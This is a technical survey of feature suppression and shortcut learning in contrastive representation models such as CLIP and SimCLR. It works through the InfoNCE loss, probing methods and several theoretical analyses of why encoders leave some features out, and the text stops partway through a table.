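# Feature suppression and shortcut learning in contrastive models: which concepts get encoded and which are left out

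## How contrastive training works and what it means to suppress a feature

Contrastive learning trains neural networks to turn images, sentences or sounds into lists of numbers that other programs can use. During training, the network receives items that belong together, such as a photograph and its caption, mixed in with items that do not, and an algorithm adjusts the network until it can pick out the true match. The best-known example is OpenAI's image-text model CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained on 400 million images paired with text from the internet, as described in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. Developers use such models to search images, classify them without labelled examples, and supply visual input to chatbots.

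A network can solve the matching task with any property that separates the true match from the rest. If an easy property is enough, the network may never encode others that are just as visible in the image and that a later user needs. Researchers call this feature suppression. They call the easy property a shortcut when it lowers the training loss but is not enough for the model's intended task. *Zero-Flow Encoders* (2026) explains that once an easy cue separates matching from non-matching pairs, the loss saturates and little incentive remains to learn anything else.

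### The loss

An encoder is a network $f$ that takes an input $x$ and returns a vector $f(x)$, called an embedding. The number of entries in this vector is fixed and is called the embedding width. Most contrastive methods rescale every embedding to length one, so they all lie on the surface of a many-dimensional sphere. The dot product of two such vectors is their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular, and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

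The standard loss, InfoNCE, comes from van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, who framed training as a multiple-choice question with one right answer. In the form that later work on suppression uses, it reads:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\log \frac{\exp(s^+/\tau)}{\exp(s^+/\tau) + \sum_{i=1}^{m} \exp(s_i/\tau)}$$

Here $x$ is an item and $x^+$ is its match; together they form a positive pair. The $x_i^-$ are $m$ other items, usually the rest of the training batch, and each forms a negative pair with $x$. The cosine similarity of $x$ to its match is $s^+ = f(x)^\top f(x^+)$, and its similarity to the $i$-th negative is $s_i = f(x)^\top f(x_i^-)$. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many such draws, and $\tau$ is the temperature. The fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the true match among all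 $m+1$ candidates.

Suppose each image shows one of ten equally common shapes in one of ten equally common colours, and the model must find the match among 100 candidates. Random guessing gives a loss of log 100, about 4.6. An encoder that represents only colour can narrow the candidates to about ten, which lowers the loss to about log 10, or 2.3. To get much lower, it must also represent shape or some other property that distinguishes images of the same colour. Van den Oord and colleagues showed that log *N* minus the loss, for *N* candidates, is a lower bound on the mutual information between the two members of a pair. A low loss therefore guarantees that the model has found a lot of shared information, but it doesn't show which information.

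The temperature $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss distinguishes between similar and dissimilar items. With a positive at similarity 0.9 and a single negative at 0.7, the model gives the positive a probability of about 60% at $\tau = 0.5$ and about 95% at $\tau = 0.07$. The temperature also determines how the training signal is divided among the negatives, since each is weighted in proportion to $e^{\text{similarity}/\tau}$. At $\tau = 0.5$, a negative at similarity 0.7 gets 2.7 times as much weight as one at 0.2. At $\tau = 0.07$ it gets more than 1,200 times as much, so nearly all the signal from the negatives comes from the few that most resemble the item being matched.

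CLIP has two encoders, one for images and one for text, which output vectors of the same width. For a batch of $N$ image-caption pairs, let $s_{ij}$ be the cosine similarity between image $i$ and caption $j$. The true pairs lie on the diagonal of this $N \times N$ grid, and the loss runs in both directions:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s_{ij}/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right]$$

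The first term scores the model's choice of a caption for image $i$, and the second scores its choice of an image for caption $i$. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs. They trained $\tau$ along with the network's weights, starting from 0.07, and capped $1/\tau$ at 100 to keep training stable.

### Alignment and uniformity

The logarithm of a fraction is a difference, so the loss comes apart into two pieces that do different work. Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, proved that as the number of negatives grows, the loss minus $\log m$ approaches

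$$-\frac{1}{\tau}\,\mathbb{E}\left[f(x)^\top f(x^+)\right] \;+\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\log \mathbb{E}_{x^-}\left[e^{f(x)^\top f(x^-)/\tau}\right].$$

The first term, alignment, is lowest when both members of every positive pair map to the same point. The second, uniformity, is lowest when the embeddings spread evenly over the whole sphere, provided an encoder that can do this exists. An encoder that maps every input to one point has perfect alignment but is useless, and the uniformity term rules it out. Spreading inputs evenly is not enough either, because an encoder could do so while mapping two crops of the same photograph to unrelated points, which the alignment term penalizes. With a finite set of images, no encoder can be perfect on both terms, because perfect alignment leaves only one point per image, and finitely many points cannot cover a sphere.

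Neither the alignment term nor the uniformity term refers to colour, shape or any other factor (a property that a dataset's designer varies on purpose). Encoding a feature helps alignment if the members of a positive pair share it, and helps uniformity if it varies widely from pair to pair. Several features may meet both conditions, and they then compete, because each could help to identify the positive pair and the loss does not require all of them.

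### What the two members of a pair share

Image-only training has no captions, so the training code uses data augmentation, randomly altering one image twice to make a positive pair of views. *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) introduced SimCLR, which crops each image, distorts its colours and blurs it. The model can match the two views using any property that survives in both, but not one that the alterations randomise.

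If cropping is the only augmentation, a contrastive network can match two crops of a photograph by their colours, which are usually similar. Chen and colleagues observed that a histogram of pixel intensities is enough to tell images apart, so they also distorted the colours. Making the distortion eight times stronger raised the accuracy of an ImageNet classifier trained on the network's output from 59.6% to 63.2%, whereas an ordinary supervised network lost about a point from the same change. However, the distortion discourages the network from encoding colour, which may be needed to classify flowers or birds.

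In image-text training, captions play the role that augmentations play in image-only training. CLIP's only augmentation is a random square crop, so the text mostly determines what a pair has in common. If the caption is "a red circle", colour and shape can help match it to its image, but size cannot unless it correlates with something the caption names. Two augmented views of an image share every property that the augmentations leave unchanged, whereas an image and its caption share only what somebody chose to write down, and people leave out most of what a photograph shows.

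### A formal definition of suppression

Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021) precisely defined what it means for a feature to be "left out" in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*. They assume that independent factors generate each image and that different combinations of factors give different images. If one factor is fixed, say shape = circle, and all the others vary as they do in the dataset, the encoder's outputs form a distribution of points on the sphere. Fixing the shape to square, triangle or any other value gives a distribution in the same way.

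- The encoder *suppresses* shape if all these distributions are identical.
- The encoder *distinguishes* shape if no two of them overlap.

An encoder whose output depends only on colour maps circles to ten points, one per colour, and maps squares to the same ten points just as often, so it suppresses shape and distinguishes colour. A second encoder that puts most circles in one region and most squares in another, with some mixing, neither suppresses nor distinguishes shape. Real networks mostly fall between the two extremes because exact equality of two distributions is an idealisation, so experimenters have to treat suppression as a matter of degree.

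This definition relies on the assumption that the factors are independent. If colour and shape were correlated because most circles in the dataset were red, the colour-only encoder would produce different distributions for circles and squares. It would then no longer count as suppressing shape, even though it encodes nothing about shape beyond what can be inferred from colour. The definition also applies to sets of factors, and an encoder can suppress each factor in a set without suppressing the set as a whole. With two colours and two shapes, for example, an encoder that outputs only whether an image belongs to the group {red circle, blue square} suppresses colour and shape individually but still encodes information about their combination.

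Other authors use the word differently. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher Contrastive Learning to Mitigate Feature Suppression*, fix a list of target features and call one suppressed if the best linear function of the embedding reproduces it with any error. This condition is far easier to meet, and they point out that a feature can count as suppressed while the embedding still contains the information. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, call a feature suppressed if it is harder to read from the trained network than from the same network before training. In its ordinary sense, the term also implies that the factor is missing because other features already satisfy the loss. None of the three definitions tests for this cause. To test for it, an experimenter has to remove the competing feature and see whether the missing factor comes back.

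### Probes and the untrained baseline

Researchers cannot inspect the full distribution of a real encoder's outputs, so they use probes, which are small classifiers or regressors. The researcher freezes the encoder, computes embeddings for images whose factors are known, trains the probe to predict one factor from the embedding, and measures the probe's accuracy on new images. A linear probe can only take weighted sums of the embedding's entries. A nonlinear probe has at least one hidden layer and can recover factors that are encoded in more complicated ways.

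Linear and nonlinear probes can give quite different results. Van den Oord and colleagues probed a contrastive speech model for 41 classes of speech sound. A linear probe reached 64.6%, and adding one hidden layer raised that to 72.5%, close to the 74.6% of a network trained on the labels from the start. But a flexible probe may also learn the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, checked for this by giving each word type a random label, which a probe can only memorise. Even a linear probe scored 71.2% on the random labels, compared with 97.2% on real parts of speech, and the gap between the two scores was much smaller for typical nonlinear probes.

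Such scores should be compared with those from an untrained network rather than with chance, because a network with random weights still passes along a lot of its input. In the speech experiment, the linear probe reached 27.6% on an untrained network, while guessing evenly among 41 classes would give about 2.4%. Hermann and Lampinen could read colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer of an untrained image network. The baseline also varies with the factor being probed. Chen, Luo and Li (2020), in *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, found that probes on a random network recognised small handwritten digits 16.5% of the time and digits four times as wide 29.0% of the time. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviews the case for such random baselines. Training's contribution is the trained score minus the untrained one, which can be negative.

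A failed linear probe is less conclusive than a successful one. *Excess Separability* (2026), summarizing this literature, notes that failure shows only that the property is not linearly readable at the layer tested.

### Four states that look alike

When a model performs badly on a factor, that factor may be in any of four states, each needing a different fix. The table shows the pattern of results that would point to each state.

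| State of the factor | Probe on the final embedding | Probe on earlier layers | Choosing between captions that differ only in this factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | At chance | At chance in all layers examined | At chance |
| Present but weak | Above chance, perhaps perfect | Above chance | Unreliable |
| Lost at the output | At chance | Above chance | At chance |
| In the image embedding, not aligned with text | Above chance | Above chance | Near chance |

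Whether a feature is absent depends on which layer is examined. The input pixels contain the feature by assumption, and the first few layers usually do too. Robinson and colleagues call a feature suppressed when it is absent from the encoder's output, which means that no probe of any kind can predict it from that output better than chance.

A weak factor is one that the network encodes accurately but that accounts for little of the embedding's total variation. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained a network to report an easy feature (the value of one input) and a hard one (whether the sum of four other inputs is odd). The network learned both perfectly, but the easy feature accounted for far more of the variance in the layer before the output, and a plot of that layer's two main directions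 of variation showed no visible trace of the hard one. The experiment used supervised networks, so it doesn't show how often contrastive models encode features accurately but weakly. Cosine similarity adds up contributions from every direction, so a factor with little variance barely affects matching, however accurately a probe can read it.

SimCLR shows that a contrastive model's output can lose information that earlier layers keep. Its training loss is applied to the output of a small extra network, the projection head, which is discarded after training. When Chen and colleagues added random rotation to the augmentations, a nonlinear probe could identify which of four rotations had been applied to an image 67.6% of the time from the layer before the head, but only 25.6% of the time from the head's output (chance is 25%). The loss rewarded the network for discarding rotation information,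 and most of that information was removed in the last layers. Something similar happens in much larger image-text models. In *Perception Encoder*, Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that the best features for tasks such as depth estimation and tracking were in the middle layers of their contrastive model, at a different depth for each task. They had to fine-tune the model to bring those features to the output.

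The last state exists only in models with two encoders. CLIP is known to be poor at telling "an orange square and a blue triangle" from "a blue square and an orange triangle". Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, tested it on computer-generated scenes with two objects, and it chose the correct one of two captions 56% of the time. But a linear probe on the image embedding alone named the colour of a given object with 96% accuracy. Their chance level of 12% is too low a baseline, because a probe that detected both colours but assigned them to the objects at random would be right about half the time. Image encoders that they trained to register colours and objects without connecting them scored 66%, which is still far below 96%. They then trained a single linear map on the text embeddings, leaving both encoders unchanged,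 and caption matching improved substantially, which could not have happened if the image encoder had dropped the information.

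## What the loss allows and which solution training picks

### How much a second factor lowers the loss

A more exact version of the earlier example with ten colours and ten shapes shows how much a colour-only encoder would gain by representing shape too. Take a very low temperature, and suppose that the encoder matches perfectly on whatever factors it represents. Any negative that agrees with the positive on those factors then ties with it, and all other negatives have no weight. If $B$ negatives tie, the true match gets probability $1/(1+B)$, so the loss is

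$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\log(1+B)\right].$$

With 100 random negatives and only colour encoded, an average of 10 negatives tie with the positive, and the loss is 2.36 nats (units of the natural logarithm). If the encoder also represents shape, and shape is independent of colour, only one negative ties on average and the loss falls to 0.57 nats, a reduction of 1.78.

Now suppose that each colour has its own usual shape, which appears 90% of the time, while the other nine shapes share the remaining 10%. The colour-only loss is still 2.36. An encoder that represents both colour and shape has a loss of 2.26 on images with the usual shape, because about nine negatives show the same combination, and 0.08 on images with an unusual one. Its average loss is 2.04, so encoding shape now lowers the loss by only 0.32 nats. Nearly three quarters of that reduction comes from the 10% of images with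 unusual shapes.

| How often a colour has its usual shape | Loss with colour only | Loss with colour and shape | Saving with 100 negatives | Saving with very many negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (independent) | 2.358 | 0.574 | 1.784 | 2.303 |
| 90% | 2.358 | 2.040 | 0.318 | 0.545 |
| 100% | 2.358 | 2.358 | 0 | 0 |

The last column is the conditional entropy of shape given colour, which is the average amount of information shape adds once colour is known. Encoding shape as well as colour reduces the loss more with larger batches, and the reduction comes close to this limit at batch sizes as large as CLIP's. If colour always predicts shape, encoding shape too doesn't reduce the loss at any batch size.

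The calculation is symmetric, so it doesn't determine which of the two factors an encoder will learn first. Probe results can also mislead. With 90% correlation, a probe on the colour-only encoder would name the shape correctly 90% of the time by guessing each colour's usual shape.

### Optimal encoders that ignore a factor

If colour and shape are independent, an encoder that ignores shape is not optimal in this example. Robinson and colleagues describe a setting in which such an encoder can be optimal. They assume that the factors are independent and that each is uniformly distributed on a sphere of the same dimension as the embedding sphere. In Proposition 1, they show that for any factor, there is an encoder that suppresses it and another that distinguishes it, and both reach the lowest possible loss in the limit of infinitely many negatives.

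The proof constructs an encoder that outputs the value of one factor, $k$, unchanged. Two augmented views of an image come from the same factor values, so their embeddings coincide and alignment is perfect. The factor is uniform on the sphere, so the embeddings are too, and Wang and Isola had already shown that no other distribution does better on uniformity. The encoder is therefore optimal whichever factor it outputs. It distinguishes factor $j$ if $k = j$ and suppresses it otherwise, because the factors are independent. The proof assumes that different images never produce the same augmented view and that the encoder can be practically any function, whether or not a network could learn it.

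A factor with ten values doesn't meet the condition, because ten colours can occupy only ten points on the sphere, which is far from uniform. In the calculation above, the encoder that ignores shape is therefore 1.78 nats worse than one that represents both factors.

The construction works because a single factor is rich enough to tell almost any two images apart. One such factor is enough for suppression, since an encoder that outputs only that factor is optimal and ignores everything else, including any ten-valued factor such as shape. An encoder that also represents shape can be optimal too. It could divide the sphere into ten regions of equal area, one per shape, and use the rich factor to spread images evenly within each region. So when a rich factor is present, minimizing the loss doesn't determine whether the encoder represents shape. In photographs, the exact texture of the background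 might be such a factor, if the augmentations preserve it.

A lower loss can even accompany a worse representation of some factors. Robinson and colleagues trained 33 encoders with different settings on images that vary in colour, shape and texture. Encoders with a lower loss tended to have a lower linear-probe error on colour but a higher one on shape and texture. This is a correlation across training settings, so it doesn't show that reducing the loss caused the higher errors. But the pattern appeared on images with ten values per factor, a case that Proposition 1 does not literally cover.

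Proposition 2 covers factors that cannot help distinguish the positive from the negatives. Colour is such a factor if the positive and all the negatives in each comparison have the same colour, even if that colour changes from one comparison to the next. Under the same assumptions as before, every optimal encoder then suppresses colour. The best arrangement spreads the images of each colour over the entire sphere, so red images and blue images have the same distribution of embeddings, which is the definition of suppression.

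This proposition is also weaker for factors with ten values. If all 100 negatives share the positive's colour, the loss gives no incentive to represent colour, but it does not force the encoder to discard it. An encoder of colour alone does no better than guessing, with a loss of log 101, or about 4.6, while an encoder of shape alone reaches 2.36. However, an optimal encoder could still place the ten red shapes at one set of ten well-spaced points and the ten blue shapes at another. This would distinguish colour without raising the loss, because red and blue images are never compared.

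Real batches rarely hold a factor completely constant. They come closest when training concentrates on hard negatives, the ones the encoder confuses with the positive. If the encoder relies on colour, these are mostly images of the same colour as the positive. Proposition 2 suggests that concentrating on them will push the encoder to represent other factors more and colour less. Robinson and colleagues observed a trade-off of this kind when they changed the temperature.

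### Why training might prefer some factors to others

When several encoders reach the same loss, something other than the loss must decide between them. Xue, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?*, argue that gradient descent, the algorithm that adjusts the weights step by step, favours simple solutions. They use the size of the weights as the measure of simplicity. Their model is small enough to solve by hand. Each input is a vector

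$$x = y\,\phi_1 v_1 + y_{\text{sub}}\,\phi_2 v_2 + \rho\,\phi_k v_k + \xi,$$

where $v_1, \dots, v_K$ are perpendicular directions, one per factor, and $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_K$ are the factors' strengths. The class $y$ is 1 for a dog and −1 for a cat, say, and the subclass $y_{\text{sub}}$ is 1 for a fluffy animal and −1 otherwise. Every image also has one irrelevant factor, chosen at random from the remaining $K-2$, whose value $\rho$ is 1 or −1. It might be the background: grass or forest. The last term, $\xi$, is noise. Augmentation redraws the noise and leaves everything else alone.

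The encoder is linear, with $p$ outputs and no rescaling to length one. In place of InfoNCE, Xue and colleagues use the spectral contrastive loss, which has neither a logarithm nor a temperature:

$$\mathcal{L} = -2\,\mathbb{E}\left[f(x)^\top f(x^+)\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\left(f(x)^\top f(x^-)\right)^2\right].$$

The first term falls as the members of a positive pair become more similar. The second term penalises nonzero dot products between the members of random pairs.

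Ignoring noise, an output that reads a single factor of variance $\lambda$ with weight $w$ contributes $-2w^2\lambda + w^4\lambda^2$ to the loss. This contribution is smallest at $w^2 = 1/\lambda$, where it equals −1 for any variance. Every factor can therefore lower the loss by the same amount, because the encoder can amplify a weak factor to match a strong one. With $p$ outputs the lowest possible loss is $-p$, and any $p$ factors achieve it. The choices differ only in their weights, since a factor with a smaller variance needs a larger weight. The minimum-norm solution, which has the smallest weights overall, therefore consists of the $p$ factors with the largest variances.

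Theorem 5.1 states this formally. It lists the variances as

$$\left[\,1,\ \phi_1^2,\ \phi_2^2,\ \frac{\phi_3^2}{K-2},\ \dots,\ \frac{\phi_K^2}{K-2}\,\right],$$

where the leading 1 stands for a constant output, which also lowers the loss by one. The irrelevant factors are divided by $K-2$ because each appears in only that fraction of the images. Suppose that $p \le K$ and that the class variance $\phi_1^2$ is not among the $p$ largest entries. Then, with high probability, some optimal encoder represents the class, but the minimum-norm encoder has no trace of it.

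In an example with four factors and four outputs, the list has five entries, so one must be left out. The class has strength 0.8, the subclass has strength 1, and each image has one of two kinds of background.

| Direction | Variance | Squared weight needed |
|---|---|---|
| Constant output | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Subclass | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Background A | 0.81 | 1.23 |
| Class | 0.64 | 1.56 |
| Background B, at strength 1 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
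| Background B, at strength 1.18 | 0.70 | 1.43 |

When background B has strength 1, the minimum-norm encoder drops it and keeps the class. If its strength rises to 1.18, encoding background B takes a smaller norm than encoding the class, so the encoder drops the class instead. The class itself has not changed, and an encoder that kept it would still have the same loss of −4. With a fifth output, the encoder would have room for all the features.

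The theorem describes the minimum-norm solution but does not prove that gradient descent finds it. To check this in simulation, Xue and colleagues trained linear encoders by gradient descent and gradually strengthened one irrelevant factor. The encoders stopped learning the class once that factor's variance exceeded the variance of the class. When the two variances were equal, some of the ten runs learned the class and others learned the irrelevant factor. It is less certain that gradient descent finds the minimum-norm solution in deeper networks. Xue and colleagues note that researchers still disagree about whether it favours small weights or low rank (weights that use few independent directions).

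Supervised contrastive training, which uses a related loss, gives some evidence from a deep network. Any two images with the same label can form a positive pair, so the encoder does not need to separate subclasses. Xue and colleagues proved that some optimal linear encoders still separate them on new images, but the minimum-norm encoder does not when the subclass factor averages zero. They then trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, with labels for only 20 broader groups. Probe accuracy on the 100 categories rose for about 200 passes through the data and then fell to a low value, while accuracy on the 20 groups did not drop. The network had learned the finer distinctions and then lost them through further training, as the preference for simple solutions would predict.

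### When a wider embedding does not help

Theorem 5.1 suggests an easy remedy, which is to add outputs. Theorem 5.4 describes a case in which this fails. Suppose there are so many irrelevant factors that almost every training image has one to itself, as if each photograph had a unique background. Suppose also that augmentation slightly changes the class and subclass but leaves the background intact. The minimum-norm encoder then ignores the class completely, however many outputs it has. (The lemma behind the theorem assumes at least one output per training image, so width is certainly not the bottleneck.)

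In this setting the background identifies each image perfectly and is the same in both views. The class only narrows the candidates to half, and its signal differs slightly between the views, so it adds nothing to the background. This resembles the rich factor in Robinson and colleagues' construction, except that here a preference for simplicity leads training to leave out the class. The remedy is therefore to change the augmentations so that they disrupt the background. In *Addressing Feature Suppression in Unsupervised Visual Representations*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2020) had already found such a case in practice, with handwritten digits on photographs of objects, and a wider embedding did not restore the digit features.

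### Tests of width and of added labels

To test the effect of embedding width, Xue and colleagues trained image networks on pictures with random bits added, which identify a picture without revealing anything about its content. Adding more bits made handwritten digits harder to recover. Widening the embedding helped, except with 15 bits, a result Xue and colleagues take as an instance of Theorem 5.4.

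They then trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, with two random bits per image. They set the network's width, which controls the number of filters, to 4, 64 or 128. Accuracy on what they call subclasses rose with width, from 34.4% to 72.0% to 76.7%. These subclasses must be the ten categories, and the "classes" must be two broader groups, animals and vehicles. The appendix has the labels the other way round, but 34.4% would be worse than guessing between two groups. Accuracy on the two groups rose from 86.7% to 97.7%. On CIFAR-100 with one random bit per image, accuracy on the finer categories rose from 11.7% to 38.5%.

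These gains can't all be due to the width of the embedding, because the setting widens every layer of the network. In a separate run, Xue and colleagues left the setting at 4 and made only the last block 16 times wider. Accuracy on the ten categories rose from 34.4% to 58.1%. The network with a setting of 64 has the same output width and reached 72.0%, so widening only the last block produced a little under two thirds of the gain from raising the setting from 4 to 64. They report no matching CIFAR runs without the random bits. Such runs would show how much a larger network improves accuracy without competing features.

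Their other remedy is to add labels. The joint loss is a weighted average of the supervised and unsupervised contrastive losses, with weight $\beta$ on the supervised part. In the linear model, the constant and the class still lower this loss by 1 each, but any other factor lowers it by only $(1-\beta)^2$, or 0.25 at $\beta = 0.5$. Every optimal encoder therefore includes the class, and the preference for small weights determines only the remaining $p-2$ places. Theorem 6.1 gives conditions under which the minimum-norm solution of the joint loss keeps both class and subclass, although either loss alone would drop one of them.

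On digits with random bits, the joint loss raised accuracy from 61.2% to 79.4%. On CIFAR-100 with a random bit, it reached 63.9% accuracy on the broad groups and 35.7% on the finer categories. The unsupervised loss alone gave 52.3% and 34.1%, and the supervised loss alone gave 61.1% and 28.1%. The labels help by changing which encoders are optimal, so the joint loss protects only labelled factors.

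### Rare features

A factor that appears in fewer images has a lower variance, so rarity alone can put it at the bottom of Xue and colleagues' list of variances. In *Theoretical Analysis of Contrastive Learning under Imbalanced Data*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) follow the effect of frequency throughout training. They train an encoder with InfoNCE plus a penalty on large weights. The encoder has one attention head (which lets the parts of an input exchange information) followed by a single layer of $m$ neurons. Each part of an input is a sum of a few features from a list of $d$, plus random noise that can be larger than the signal. The two inputs in a positive pair contain the same features, and negatives are independent of each other. The parameter $\epsilon_j$ sets how often feature $j$ appears.

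Early in training, at each step of size $\eta$, a neuron's weight along feature $j$ grows by a factor of about

$$1 - \eta\lambda + \epsilon_j\,\frac{\eta\, C \log\log d}{d},$$

where $C$ is a constant and $\lambda$ is now the strength of the penalty on large weights. Growth is exponential, at a rate that depends on frequency, so small differences compound. If one feature is twice as common as another and the penalty is negligible, the common one will have grown a hundredfold by the time the rare one has grown tenfold. Meanwhile, the weights along pure noise shrink.

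Later, some neurons respond to a single feature while others respond to mixtures. Theorem 3.1 describes the neurons at convergence. A neuron's weight on one of its main features lies in a range proportional to $\epsilon_j/\epsilon_{\max}$, where $\epsilon_{\max}$ is the frequency of the most common feature. If one feature is ten times rarer than another, both ends of its range are ten times lower. For each feature, at least about $m\,d^{-(\epsilon_{\max}/\epsilon_{\min})^2}$ neurons respond to it alone. This lower bound is about $m/d$ when all features are equally common, but only about $m/d^4$ when the most common feature is twice as common as the rarest.

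The second result is a lower bound, so the real number of specialised neurons could be much higher. The bound is the same for every feature in the dataset, so it does not show that rare features get fewer specialised neurons than common ones. The result about weights is more informative. It shows that this model encodes a rare feature weakly, though a probe could still find it. This happens even when no easier feature competes with the rare one, so rarity is a separate cause from the competition that "feature suppression" usually implies.

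Liao and colleagues also analyse a correction that ignores the neurons with the smallest weights when computing the loss but still updates all neurons. The ignored neurons are mostly the ones that respond to rare features, so leaving them out raises the loss on images with those features and gives those images more influence on training. Liao and colleagues prove that, in their model, the final weight on the rarest feature then no longer depends on how rare it is.

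The experiments on real photographs used data in which the largest class was 100 times as common as the smallest. With the correction, probe accuracy rose from 74.2% to 81.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 47.1% to 54.9% on CIFAR-100. The accuracy gap between the most common and rarest fifths of the classes shrank from 7.1 to 4.4 points on CIFAR-100 but barely changed on CIFAR-10, from 5.7 to 5.6. The CIFAR-10 improvement was therefore not specific to rare classes, although the theory suggests it should be. These experiments also vary the frequency of whole classes, whereas the theorem is about individual features, which several classes may share.

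### Whether training gets stuck

Li and colleagues explain suppression as a failure of optimisation. They treat the embeddings of a finite dataset as points that can move freely on the sphere. Suppose the points have reached their best arrangement in a space with too few dimensions to hold all the information about the images. Padding every vector with zeros to a larger width doesn't change the dot products, so the loss stays the same and the gradient only gains zeros. The padded arrangement is therefore a stationary point in the larger space, and it holds no more information than before.

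Li and colleagues prove that such a point is either a local minimum, where every small change raises the loss, or a saddle point, where some changes lower it. Their plot of the best possible loss against width is almost flat beyond 200 dimensions, so the padded arrangement can be nearly as good as the best one, which would make it hard for training to leave.

The argument has a gap, because training can escape a saddle point much more easily than a local minimum. When many points are spread evenly around the equator of an ordinary sphere, the padded arrangement is a saddle point, because moving some points up and others down reduces the crowding and lowers the loss. The proof also assumes that every small change to the low-dimensional arrangement raises the loss to second order, but rotating all the points together never changes the loss. The result can hold only if such rotations are excluded.

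Calder and Lee (2026) make a stronger claim in *Dynamics Over Landscape*. They consider encoders that collapse the data onto a few symmetrically placed points and give the same output for every augmented view of an image. They conclude that such an encoder is a strict local minimum of the loss, up to rotation, even if it assigns images to points regardless of what the images show. In their numerical examples, the loss falls as the number of points increases and then levels off, so many different arrangements have almost the same loss.

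Their proof of stability, however, considers only changes that move all the images at a point together. Different images at the same point are negatives of each other, and moving them apart would generally lower the loss. The levelling-off is better supported than the claim about traps. Because of it, further distinctions may lower the loss very little, so training could be slow to make them even if there are no traps.

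Calder and Lee conclude that the loss cannot explain why contrastive training usually works, so they study the network's training dynamics instead. Adjusting the network's weights in response to one image also moves the embeddings of other images. Under a specific assumption about how augmentations connect the data, they prove that clusters separate once this coupling is sufficiently stronger within clusters than between them. In their experiments on shapes, photographs, text and differential equations, coupling within clusters rose sharply relative to coupling between them before the clusters separated. They do not prove that training must reach the threshold for separation.

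### Telling the explanations apart

The proofs differ so much in their assumptions that they are hardly competing accounts of the same situation.

| Analysis | Loss | Encoder | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | InfoNCE, infinitely many negatives | Points that move freely on the sphere | Any finite dataset |
| Robinson and colleagues | InfoNCE, infinitely many negatives | Almost any function onto the sphere | Independent factors, each uniform on a sphere |
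| Xue and colleagues, Theorem 5.1 | Spectral | Linear, minimum norm, at most $K$ outputs | Balanced two-valued factors in perpendicular directions, and far more input dimensions than the square of the number of augmented images |
| Xue and colleagues, Theorem 5.4 | Spectral | Linear, minimum norm, any large width | An irrelevant factor unique to each image, which augmentation preserves |
| Liao and colleagues | InfoNCE with a penalty on large weights | One attention head and one layer of neurons | Sparse, independent features with Gaussian noise |
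| Calder and Lee, on local minima | InfoNCE at a fixed temperature | Any function onto the sphere that ignores augmentation | Any data that the encoder maps to symmetric clusters |

None of these theorems covers a deep network trained on natural images. They all assume two views of one input, so image-caption pairs need separate theorems.

The explanations make different predictions about the loss of an encoder that has suppressed a factor. If Robinson and colleagues' conditions hold, that loss is already as low as it can be, so there is no reason to expect more training or a better optimiser to bring the factor back. Xue and colleagues' model makes the same prediction for a given width. It also predicts that repeated runs should drop the same low-variance factor unless there is a tie. If training is stuck or slow, as Li and colleagues suppose, the loss should be somewhat above the minimum,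 and a different starting point might recover the factor.

In the example with ten independent colours and shapes, an encoder that captures only colour has a loss 1.78 nats higher than an encoder of both could reach. Because encoding both gives a lower loss, a colour-only encoder would have to result from too little width, incomplete training or a network that cannot represent shape well. With 90% correlation, the gap shrinks to 0.32 nats and would be much easier to miss. Measuring the gap requires knowing the lowest achievable loss. Researchers can calculate it for synthetic images, whose factors are known, but not for web photographs.

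## What happens in theory when captions leave concepts out

Suppose, as in the earlier example of a red circle, that captions always name an object's colour and shape but never its size, and that size is independent of both. Van den Oord and colleagues showed that the ideal score for an image $x$ and a caption $c$ is, up to a constant,

$$\log\frac{p(c\mid x)}{p(c)},$$

which measures how much more likely the caption is for this image than for a random one. A small red circle and a large red circle are equally likely to have the caption "a red circle", so their ideal scores are the same for every caption. An encoder that ignores size can reach the lowest possible loss.

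In the earlier example with 100 negatives, an image-only encoder that already represents colour and shape could lower its loss from 0.57 to 0.31 nats by also representing size, if objects come in two equally common sizes and augmentation leaves size unchanged. If the encoder is trained with captions that never mention size, representing size leaves the loss at 0.57 nats.

The image encoder may also be able to keep object size without increasing the loss. Suppose that the text embeddings leave one dimension unused, and that the image encoder puts a tenth of each embedding's squared length there, with a positive sign for large objects and a negative sign for small ones. Every image-caption similarity then shrinks by the same factor, $\sqrt{0.9}$, or about 0.95. CLIP trains its temperature, so it can lower $\tau$ by that factor too, unless $\tau$ has reached its limit, and leave the loss unchanged.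 The loss alone therefore doesn't determine whether the encoder keeps size, so any theory that predicts it will drop size needs a further assumption.

### Minimally sufficient representations

In *Demonstrating and Reducing Shortcuts in Vision-Language Representation Learning*, Bleeker, Hendriksen and colleagues (2024) assume that training keeps as little information as possible. Their example is a photograph with two captions: "a couple of boats and a red car" (A) and "a couple of boats and car on a street" (B). They use entropy $H$ and mutual information $I$ to divide the information in the image $x$ into four parts.

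| Part of the image's information | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
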